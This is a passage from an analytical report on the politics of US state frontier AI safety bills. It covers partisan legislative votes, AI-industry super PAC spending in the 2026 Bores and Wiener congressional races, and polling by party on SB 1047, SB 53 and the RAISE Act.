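| California Senate, SB 53, May 28, 2025 | US House had passed the moratorium six days earlier | 10 of 10 |
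| New York Senate, RAISE Act, June 12, 2025 | US Senate was considering the moratorium | 21 of 22 |
| New York Assembly, RAISE Act, June 12, 2025 | US Senate was considering the moratorium | At least 16 of 47 |
| California Assembly, SB 53, September 12, 2025 | US Senate had removed the moratorium in July | 4 of 20 |
| California Senate, SB 53, September 13, 2025 | US Senate had removed the moratorium in July | Probably 2 of 10 at most |
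| Utah House committee, HB 286, January 27, 2026 | Trump had signed his executive order in December | 6 of 7 |
| Illinois Senate, SB 315, May 24, 2026 | White House had asked Congress for preemption in March | At least 12 of 19 |
| Illinois House, SB 315, May 27, 2026 | White House had asked Congress for preemption in March | At least 32 of 40 |

Republican support was lowest in California, which voted in September 2025, soon after Congress rejected the moratorium. Sacks' attack on Anthropic, Trump's demand for one federal standard and the executive order all came later. By the time Illinois voted in May 2026, legislators had been hearing the argument against state laws for a year, but most Republicans there still voted yes.

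The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. The two legislatures voted on different bills, and industry opposition was much weaker in Illinois than in California. The administration had also proposed in July 2025 to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. California's Republicans could have known about that proposal before they voted in September. Without a year of federal criticism, a few more Republicans might have voted for the Illinois bill.

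The White House had more success blocking individual bills in Republican states, where leaders of the president's party decided what came up for a vote. Utah's HB 286 died after White House officials intervened, and Tennessee's bill apparently did too.

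## What happened when the bills' authors ran for Congress?

Alex Bores, who carried the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, came second in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat on June 23, 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won San Francisco's House seat in November. Each man's main rival was another Democrat who also wanted to regulate AI, so neither electorate had to choose between a supporter and an opponent of frontier safety laws.

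The donors disagreed more than the candidates did. A super PAC network with money from OpenAI's president spent about $8 million to defeat Bores, and a rival network with money from Anthropic and its staff spent $15 million to elect him.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI under a single national law. Three households supplied nearly all of its disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of federal filings. Smaller donors include the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), Palantir co-founder Joe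 Lonsdale.

The network says its funds have topped $125 million, Particle News reports, but its filings show $80.8 million. The difference may be pledges or money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The super PAC seems to have raised little in the spring of 2026. It had $51.1 million at the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. It then passed $20 million to its affiliates and had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

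Those affiliates buy the advertising, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used the same structure in 2024, and the two networks share a strategist. Having a committee for each party lets the same donors fund advertising in both parties' primaries, which decide who represents most congressional districts.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, Gizmodo reported. In an early advertisement, the group argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

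That is an odd reason to oppose a candidate for Congress, since Congress doesn't write state laws and Bores, who did, would have left Albany if elected. The complaint makes more sense if the network expected him to vote against overriding state laws, or to write strict federal ones, as he had promised.

Leading the Future may also have wanted to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that criticized SB 53, said such strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that Leading the Future was telling politicians they will become targets if they regulate AI without the industry's input, while its opponents were telling such politicians they can count on support.

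### Public First

Those opponents are the Public First network. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors private, as Build American AI can. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs the network's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values.

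Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the other donors are unknown, so it is impossible to tell how much of the total came from people connected to Anthropic.

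Anthropic's staff also gave almost $3.2 million directly to the network's lead super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and nearly as much from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. It notes that critics think Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in how Congress regulates AI, and neither side's money is good evidence about which rules would be best.

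### The New York primary

Bores was one of eight candidates for the seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had once worked for Nadler. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act. He also supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios, so on that issue at least he was no friendlier to the industry than Bores.

Leading the Future's side spent first, but Bores' supporters later overtook it by a wide margin:

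| AI-related super PAC spending, to date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19, 2026 | $1.1m | $0.45m |
| March | $1.9m | $0.6m |
| June 4 | $4.2m | $5.5m |
| Final | $8.2m | About $19m |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and the March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The June count is also from Transformer. The final total spent against Bores comes from Citation Needed, and the total spent for him comes from Rogelberg. Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent over $10 million, but the filings show about $8.2 million.

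Most of the money for Bores appeared in the final three weeks. Jobs and Democracy's total rose from $3.0 million in early June to $15.03 million in the final filings. Some of that money can be traced to Anthropic employees, four of whom gave Public First's lead super PAC $2.1 million between June 8 and June 11. Transformer reports that the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy on June 12.

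The rest came from other committees. City & State (2026) mentions a super PAC that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded to help Bores.

People at OpenAI funded both sides of the race, so "OpenAI against Anthropic" is not quite an accurate description. By early June, OpenAI employees had made 21 contributions to Bores' campaign, worth $57,500, while their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him. Anthropic employees had given the campaign $186,000 and Google employees $73,800.

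Particle News reports that both networks, despite their donors' interest in AI, mostly left it out of their advertisements in the 2026 primaries and talked about immigration, Donald Trump and health care instead. Advertisements against Bores attacked the RAISE Act early on, then turned to his past job at Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder had helped fund the network behind them.

Lasher had 39.1 percent of the vote and Bores 35.0 in a late Associated Press count, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg reports that Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

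Leading the Future had therefore defeated its target without getting a friendlier nominee, and Public First had spent $15 million without electing its champion.

### The San Francisco race

Wiener ran for the seat of Nancy Pelosi, the retiring former speaker. In California, candidates of all parties run in one primary, and the top two advance to the general election. In June, Wiener took 41 percent of the vote, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan took about 29 percent, and Saikat Chakrabarti took nearly 15 percent, according to preliminary results in *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026). All three are Democrats, so the November election was between two Democrats, though voters of every party could take part.

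Chan conceded to Wiener on November 4, when he led by 55.5 percent to 44.5, according to Zhou and Rivano Barros (2026) in *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but there is no sign that she preferred Chan because of the bill. Chan also wanted to rein in AI, but she and Wiener disagreed about how to do it, according to Pho (2026) in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*.

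No AI super PAC spent directly for or against Wiener, according to Transformer's list of California races. However, Public First Action gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a local super PAC that supported him. Most of it seems to have arrived in October, when Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported a $3 million contribution that might have exceeded everything Chan's campaign had raised. By comparison, Abundant Future's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) disclosed $126,054 in late August for a mailing about Wiener.

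Abundant Future was a San Francisco political group before it began channeling AI money. Its donors include Larsen, who also helped Bores, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator. Mission Local (2026) reported that the group spent $764,000 during the primary attacking Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Wiener opposed two proposed taxes on the very rich and on large businesses, and The Intercept (2026) linked his position to Larsen's and Tan's priorities. These donors may have supported him for reasons that had little to do with frontier models.

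Chan also had outside help from Chakrabarti, who spent $1.4 million over the summer on her race and others around the country, according to Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF’s left* (2026). Gilman and Zhou's *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (2026) reports that Wiener still dominated the fundraising in mid-October, but that he and Chan had the same amount left to spend.

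Chan used the support from an AI-funded group against Wiener. At an October debate, she questioned whether he could be independent of the industry, and he replied that he had regulated it (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). 48 Hills (2026), a local site critical of Wiener, pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also given Wiener's campaign $3,000.

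Bores and Wiener had each written a frontier safety law, yet critics in their cities attacked them for being too close to the technology industry, citing Palantir against Bores and Anthropic against Wiener. This suggests that campaigners saw little to gain in telling these voters that a candidate regulated AI too much.

Leading the Future may have left Wiener alone because he was hard to beat. He led his race from the start and had represented San Francisco in the State Senate for years. Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. If the network wanted to make an example of someone, it had a better chance of defeating Bores. It has not explained its choice. Still, Wiener's case shows that writing even the strictest of these bills was not enough to make a candidate a target.

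Wiener takes office in January, joining a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI nationally. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, questions how much influence a freshman will have. But Wiener will get a vote on any federal law that would replace SB 53.

### Did the money favor a party?

Both networks spent money on candidates of both parties. The table combines Citation Needed's figures for Leading the Future with Transformer's figures for Public First's two spending committees, which run to December 1.

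| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6m | $17.9m |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8m | $7.0m |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2m | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $1.4m |
| Total | $37.6m | $26.4m |

At first, each network appears to favor one party. Leading the Future spent 64 percent of its candidate support on Republicans, and the only candidate it attacked was a Democrat. Public First spent most of its support on Democrats and attacked only Republicans.

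Bores accounts for much of this contrast. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Democrats, all of it opposing him, while Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him. Outside his race, Public First's committees spent $7.0 million supporting Republicans and only $2.9 million supporting Democrats. Adding the $3.5 million for Abundant Future brings the Democratic figure to $6.4 million, which is still less than the Republican figure. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and both networks spent more on them than on Democrats outside the New York race.

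The attack on Bores can't have been an attempt to help Republicans, because it came in a Democratic primary, where it could only help another Democrat. In Utah, each network backed a candidate from the party the other would be expected to support. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Democrat, in one House district, and Public First spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Republican, in another.

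The case that policy mattered more than party is incomplete, however, because Leading the Future spent nothing against any Republican, even though some Republicans had also defended state AI laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that by mid-March the group had spent only on Republicans in Texas, although it had promised to support both parties. Its leaders may have wanted to avoid a fight with the president's party, or they may not have found a Republican candidate for Congress as closely identified with frontier safety as Bores.

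Republican sponsors of frontier bills would be the best test, but few of them ran for federal office. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* names eight Republicans whom Public First's Republican arm supported and two whom it opposed. None of the ten sponsored the Utah, Michigan or Tennessee bills. Doug Fiefia, the Utah sponsor, campaigned against AI super PAC money, but he was running for the State Senate. Leading the Future planned to spend in some state races too, according to NOTUS, but federal filings don't cover those races, so it is unknown whether the group spent against him.

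Jay Obernolte, the Republican author of the federal FRONTIER Act, won reelection to Congress in California with support from the industry's side. Super PACs that Transformer classes as "pro-innovation" spent $400,130 to help him. The support fits Leading the Future's stated preference for federal rules over a patchwork of state laws, although the group might have supported him anyway because he is an established Republican incumbent.

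At least one other group, Innovation Council Action, planned to choose its candidates by scoring lawmakers on how well they backed Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks supports the group. Spending based on those scores would push frontier safety toward a partisan split more directly than Leading the Future's spending has.

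### Did the spending decide the races?

Leading the Future's $8 million may have kept Bores from winning the nomination, or it may have helped him come close. He lost by about four points, so many things could have changed the result. Calvin told Axios that the backlash against the attacks "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Michigan Public likewise reported that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores' profile.

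Calvin works for a group that wants frontier safety laws, so he has a reason to say that attacking their authors backfires. His account also leaves out the $19 million that Bores' supporters spent. Bores became well known while one side attacked him and the other promoted him, so the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone. Polls during the campaign didn't settle the question either. In March, each network gave Transformer a poll that supported its own account, and the two polls disagreed sharply.

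Lasher had other advantages. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that he was the expected winner, that Nadler, Governor Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and that a super PAC funded by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. He campaigned on housing and the cost of living. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reports that Israel was also an issue, though he and Bores held similar views on it. The AI networks spent $27 million between them, but the vote was not a referendum on AI, because the top two candidates had both put their names to the same AI law.

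The San Francisco result is even weaker evidence about the effect of AI money. Wiener led Chan by 12 points in June's preliminary count and by 11 in November, and most of Public First Action's money arrived between the two. The money may still have helped, since without it Chan might have won over more of the voters whose first choice had lost. But Wiener was already the favorite, and the $3 million gift came only three weeks before the election.

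The networks' overall records are no better as evidence that they influence elections. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article reprinted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First's only loss at that point was Bores. Kovacevich points out that these groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. A donor who picks likely winners will have a good record even if the advertising changes no votes.

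If Leading the Future attacked Bores to frighten other legislators, early evidence suggests that it did not deter most of them. It had been attacking him for months when Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026. They knew the network well, because it had just spent more than $1 million on each of two candidates in the state's Democratic congressional primaries. However, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, so voting for it carried less risk than sponsoring a bill that the whole industry opposed. The number of legislators who sponsor frontier bills in the 2027 sessions will be a harder test, since they will decide after seeing Bores lose and Wiener win.

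## Do voters divide by party over these bills?

Voters divide by party over these bills, but much less than legislators do. In every poll on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act with results by party, support was 5 to 27 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. In the California Assembly's vote on SB 1047, the gap was more than 60 points. More Republican voters backed each bill than opposed it.

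These opinions are soft, however. The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than the party of the person answering.

### Polls on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Most of the polling comes from people with a stake in the result. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter regulation and uses polls to press lawmakers for it, produced three of the five California polls on SB 1047: *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* in August, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* in September. After critics objected to its earlier questions, AIPI wrote the September ones with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of the bill.

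The other two California polls list no client. Supporters of the bill cited David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the results in a memo from the polling firm Bold Decision, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). In New York, the pollster himself announced the RAISE Act result in a sponsored article, *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* (Shelter, 2025).

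The table gives the percentage supporting each bill and the party gap in points.

| Bill and dates | Pollster and sample | Description of the bill | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 18–22, 2024 | David Binder Research, 800 likely voters | Protection from catastrophe | 77 | 82 | 73 | 73 | 9 |
| SB 1047, July 9, 2024 | AIPI, 1,000 Californians | Both sides' arguments | 59 | 71 | 51 | 44 | 27 |
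| SB 1047, August 4–5, 2024 | AIPI, 1,000 voters | The bill as then written | 65 | 72 | 62 | 57 | 15 |
| SB 1047, August 9–12, 2024 | Bold Decision, 1,005 likely voters | Burden on business | 28 | – | – | – | – |
| SB 1047, September 13–14, 2024 | AIPI with Ball, 1,018 likely voters | Both sides' arguments | 62 | 68 | 58 | 53 | 15 |
| RAISE Act, May 15–20, 2025 | Beacon Research, 1,002 registered voters | Tests for catastrophic risks, with safeguards if needed | 84 | 87 | 71 | 82 | 5 |

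Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed in a press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, that polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047. "Bipartisan" is fair, but "overwhelming" fits the May poll better than the July one, in which 44 percent of Republicans supported the bill and 33 percent opposed it.

Small changes between these polls are weak evidence that opinion changed. The August survey had a margin of error of 4.9 points for the whole sample. If a quarter of the respondents were Republicans, the margin for Republicans was about 10 points, so the rise in their support from 44 percent in July to 57 percent in August could be largely due to chance.

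Economic Security Project Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, also polled voters nationwide. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 percent of 1,136 registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but gives no results by party.

### The missing poll on SB 53

Nobody seems to have published a poll on SB 53 with results by party. The nearest substitute for California is a survey of 1,601 adults by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. Californians wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide detailed plans for preventing harm. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put safety ahead of innovation.

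A Massachusetts poll comes closer to SB 53's terms. For its *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), The MassINC Polling Group asked 1,264 registered voters between June 23 and July 1 about a state proposal with the same reporting deadlines and maximum fine as SB 53. Anthropic paid for the poll. Respondents supported the whole package by 75 percent to 13, after a description that mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and mass casualties but no objections.

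The pollster's slides, Koczela (2026), in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, break down the answers on nine separate rules. On average, 75 percent of Democrats, 71 percent of independents and others, and 56 percent of Republicans strongly supported them. That is a 19-point gap in strong support, with a Republican majority still in favor. (The public broadcaster's report, GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026), mistakenly gives the Republicans' 56 percent as the average for all voters, which was 68.)

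### Protection from catastrophe or a burden on business

Two polls on SB 1047 show especially clearly how wording affects support. David Binder Research asked about a proposal to require companies to test the most powerful new AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could help someone disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or be held accountable by the attorney general. The question included no mention of cost or opposition, and 77 percent supported the proposal.

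Rosenblatt asked about the same bill in August without mentioning any danger. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create a new state agency to "determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. Of the respondents, 28 percent supported the bill, 46 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral.

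The startup claim was misleading because the bill targeted very expensive models, but the catastrophe question was also one-sided. The summer's lobbying alone can't explain the 49-point difference in support, since AIPI found 65 percent in favor less than a week before the Bold Decision poll.

Bold Decision published no results by party, so its poll can't show whether the hostile wording moved Republicans more. The best available comparison is between the May question, which gave only the supporters' case, and AIPI's July question, which also gave the opponents' case about red tape, lost innovation and companies leaving the state:

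| | Supporters' case only (May) | Both cases (July) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 82% | 71% | −11 |
| Independents | 73% | 51% | −22 |
| Republicans | 73% | 44% | −29 |

The two polls sampled different people by different methods, but a 29-point drop is too large to be due to chance alone. It suggests that the argument about business burdens works best on Republicans. In September, AIPI and Ball presented a different argument against the bill, that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and 53 percent of Republicans supported the bill. This is consistent with the argument about business burdens reducing Republican support more, although the difference is within the margin of error.

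The July poll also shows what Republicans disliked. AIPI asked the same respondents about parts of the bill one at a time, without arguments on either side:

| Provision of SB 1047 | Dem. support | Rep. support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown capability | 79% | 70% | 9 |
| Testing for catastrophic abilities | 75% | 59% | 16 |
| Safety measures for advanced models | 83% | 66% | 17 |
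| Liability for catastrophic harm | 80% | 63% | 17 |
| A public computing platform | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| A new state Frontier Model Division | 68% | 36% | 32 |

Most Republicans liked the duties on companies, including the shutdown requirement that industry witnesses attacked in the Legislature, but only about a third liked the new state office that would enforce them. SB 53 created no comparable regulator, so one might have expected Republican voters to prefer it. Republicans who distrust a California agency may still support a federal one. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), based on surveys in competitive states and districts, reports that large majorities of both parties favored a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

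### Naming politicians and parties

When pollsters name well-known people, they give voters a shortcut to an opinion. In September 2024, AIPI and Ball first asked respondents whether they agreed more with the supporters' arguments or the critics', and 61 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans chose the supporters'. They then named supporters, including Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large labor union, and critics, including Nancy Pelosi and London Breed.

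When the question included the names, 50 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans sided with the supporters, according to AIPI. The party gap shrank from 15 points to 3, almost entirely because Democrats' answers changed. Some Democrats may have followed Pelosi, but the arguments also changed between the two questions, so the names may not explain the whole change.

The names in that question gave mixed signals about party. In November 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress gave much clearer ones, in an online poll of 2,257 likely voters about blocking state AI laws. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows how answers changed as the questions became more partisan:

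| Question | Answer | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill in Congress would stop states from regulating AI (no party named) | States should be allowed to | 57% | 47% | 10 |
| Republicans want this in the annual defense bill; Democrats object | It should not be in the defense bill | 65% | 32% | 33 |
| What should Democrats do if Republicans insist? | Refuse to support the defense bill | 71% | 18% | 53 |

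The whole increase can't be attributed to party labels, because the later questions were also about military funding and legislative tactics. A Republican who likes state AI laws could reasonably side with the party on those issues. Between the earlier and later questions, the pollsters had also asked Democrats alone a series of questions tying the bill to Donald Trump. Still, the poll shows that an issue with a 10-point gap between the parties can produce a very partisan fight once the parties treat it as a contest.

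*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey experiment with almost 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone are researchers at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has campaigned against preemption. Each respondent considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate for their district, who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether the candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

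Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both parties' voters. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters turned sharply against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in the states where he did worst, they favored such candidates.

One explanation is that a Republican in California or New York sees federal preemption as protection from a Democratic legislature, while a Republican in Utah sees it as an attack on a Republican one. If so, complaints of "blue-state overreach" appeal mainly to Republicans in blue states. However, the experiment did not cover frontier safety, and Toscano and Stone advise treating what people say about changing their votes with some skepticism.

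### Preemption and state laws

Republican voters have opposed blocking state AI laws in most polls that didn't frame the question as a fight between the parties, though by smaller margins than Democrats. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that Republicans opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 by 50 percent to 31. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that in November of that year, Trump voters opposed putting preemption in the defense bill by 43 percent to 25, and Kamala Harris's voters by 70 to 14. Both organizations opposed preemption.

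Voters do divide by party when the alternative to state rules is a federal rule rather than no rule. Demand Progress also asked whether states should be able to go beyond a minimum federal standard. Democrats said yes by 61 percent to 24, but Republicans preferred a single national standard by 46 to 38. This split is relevant to the 2026 bills in Congress, which include federal standards.

In May 2026 Public Policy Polling surveyed the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House draft's two main authors. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 percent of likely voters in Obernolte's Republican-held California district and 63 percent in Trahan's Democratic-held Massachusetts district opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk, a difference of only 7 points. But the Tech Oversight Project was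 campaigning against the draft, and the word "weaken" assumes the draft would loosen rules that its supporters say it would strengthen.

Voters' views on who should regulate look contradictory until one compares the questions:

- Asked who should take the lead, 52 percent of Americans chose the federal government and 15 percent the states in early 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Exactly 15 percent of each party chose the states.
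- Asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive or leave AI to the federal government, Californians chose their state by 47 percent to 34 in the poll by AIPI and Ball.
- Asked whether their state should lead or wait for Washington, Massachusetts voters chose to lead by 66 percent to 21. Of those who preferred to wait, 47 percent opposed state rules even if Congress never acted, which is only about 10 percent of all voters.

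Most people seem to want a federal law and, until there is one, a state law. Wiener said much the same in his hearings. Bold Decision's finding that Californians preferred federal to state policy by 2 to 1 is therefore probably accurate, but it doesn't show they wanted California to do nothing.

### A check against national surveys

National polls not tied to a particular bill show a similar pattern. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is within the range of the California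 polls. Only 7 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too much.

Polls about testing show similar majorities. In a June 2026 AIPI poll, 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Republican voters in a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred mandatory to voluntary testing. Ball, who had since led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

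The parties do divide over China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) summarizes a September poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split over whether to reduce that danger by slowing down, at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. None of the California questions mentioned China, so the results may understate how much Republican support the bills would lose in a real campaign.

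There are also early signs that voters connect AI regulation with a party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, and that Democrats' opinion has since worsened while Republicans' has improved. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, describes a significant Democratic advantage on AI. Neither finding measures opinion of the bills, because a Republican who trusts Democrats more on AI, or who thinks well of OpenAI, could either support or oppose a safety law.

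### How firm these opinions are

Few voters had heard much about the bills. The MassINC Polling Group found that, after two years of debate over frontier laws in other states, only 13 percent of Massachusetts voters had heard at least a fair amount about their own lawmakers' efforts, while 81 percent had heard little or nothing. Most respondents were therefore reacting to a few sentences they had just read or heard.

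Voters gave some answers that are hard to reconcile. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 44 percent of California Republicans supported SB 1047. Yet when the same Republicans were asked how aggressive the bill was, 53 percent called it "just right" and another 23 percent said it didn't go far enough. The second question had no "not sure" option, so many people without a view must have chosen the middle answer.

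Agreement in a poll is also weak evidence of how people will vote. In the same survey, 30 percent of Republicans said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, 25 percent said less likely, and 45 percent said it would make no difference. In New York, Shelter reported that 64 percent of voters would be more likely to back a candidate who supported the RAISE Act and 4 percent less likely. People who have just heard about a danger readily say they would reward someone for preventing it, but they rarely vote on that one issue. Obernolte won reelection although 43 percent of his surveyed constituents had said that weakening California's laws would count against a candidate.

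### Voters compared with legislators

The fairest comparison for SB 1047 uses AIPI's July poll, because legislators also heard both sides. Counting only respondents with an opinion, to match the votes-cast figures for the Assembly, gives these results:

- Democratic voters: 71 ÷ (71 + 10) = 88 percent in favor, compared with 87 percent of Assembly Democrats.
- Republican voters: 44 ÷ (44 + 33) = 57 percent in favor, compared with 18 percent of Assembly Republicans.

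Democrats in the Assembly voted almost exactly as Democratic voters answered. Republicans account for the whole difference between the 31-point party gap among voters and the 69-point gap among legislators. In New York, the poll found a 5-point party gap on the RAISE Act. That is close to the result in the state Senate, where Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats, but the state's Assembly may have been far more divided.

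Pressure from business may explain much of the Republican difference in California. Throughout the summer of 2024, legislators heard the description of SB 1047 that Bold Decision later tested, and voters who heard only that description also turned against the bill. The poll on voting intentions suggests that Republican legislators had little to fear from their own voters, however the legislators voted on the bill.

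Republican politicians may also be wary of AI regulation because they are wary of regulation in general, while their voters treat AI as an exception. Demand Progress found that 61 percent of Republicans worried more about the government regulating business too much than too little, but 62 percent worried more about it regulating AI too little. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports that Republican and Democratic officials had fairly similar views of AI's effects but differed more over what to do about them. By 2023, a majority of the Republican officials supported government regulation of AI.

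## Does party or the presence of AI companies explain where the bills arise?

Party control better explains where frontier safety bills have become law than where legislators introduce them. Democrats control California, New York and Illinois, the only three states with such laws. But legislators have introduced bills in at least eleven states, and Democrats lack full control of five of those states. The location of AI companies explains less, since seven of the eleven states have no frontier developer's headquarters or major site.

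Copying explains much of the rest. Legislators in Democratic and Republican states have reused California's text, often with help from the same advocacy groups.

### What each explanation predicts

If ideology drives the bills, they should appear and pass in Democratic states whether or not AI companies are there. This expectation is reasonable because Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* describes Republicans as tending to favor minimal AI regulation for the sake of growth and Democrats as generally favoring proactive rules. Republican bills should be rare, though a few wouldn't refute the idea.

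If industry location drives the bills, they should arise in the states where AI companies are located. However, a local industry could either encourage or discourage regulation. Legislators can learn from the people who build the models, and the state has a strong claim to regulate companies headquartered there, but it also has jobs and tax revenue to lose. On SB 53, Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill* says California's lead makes sense because most of the leading companies operate there. It also says Governor Newsom's need for their campaign money makes him reluctant to regulate them.

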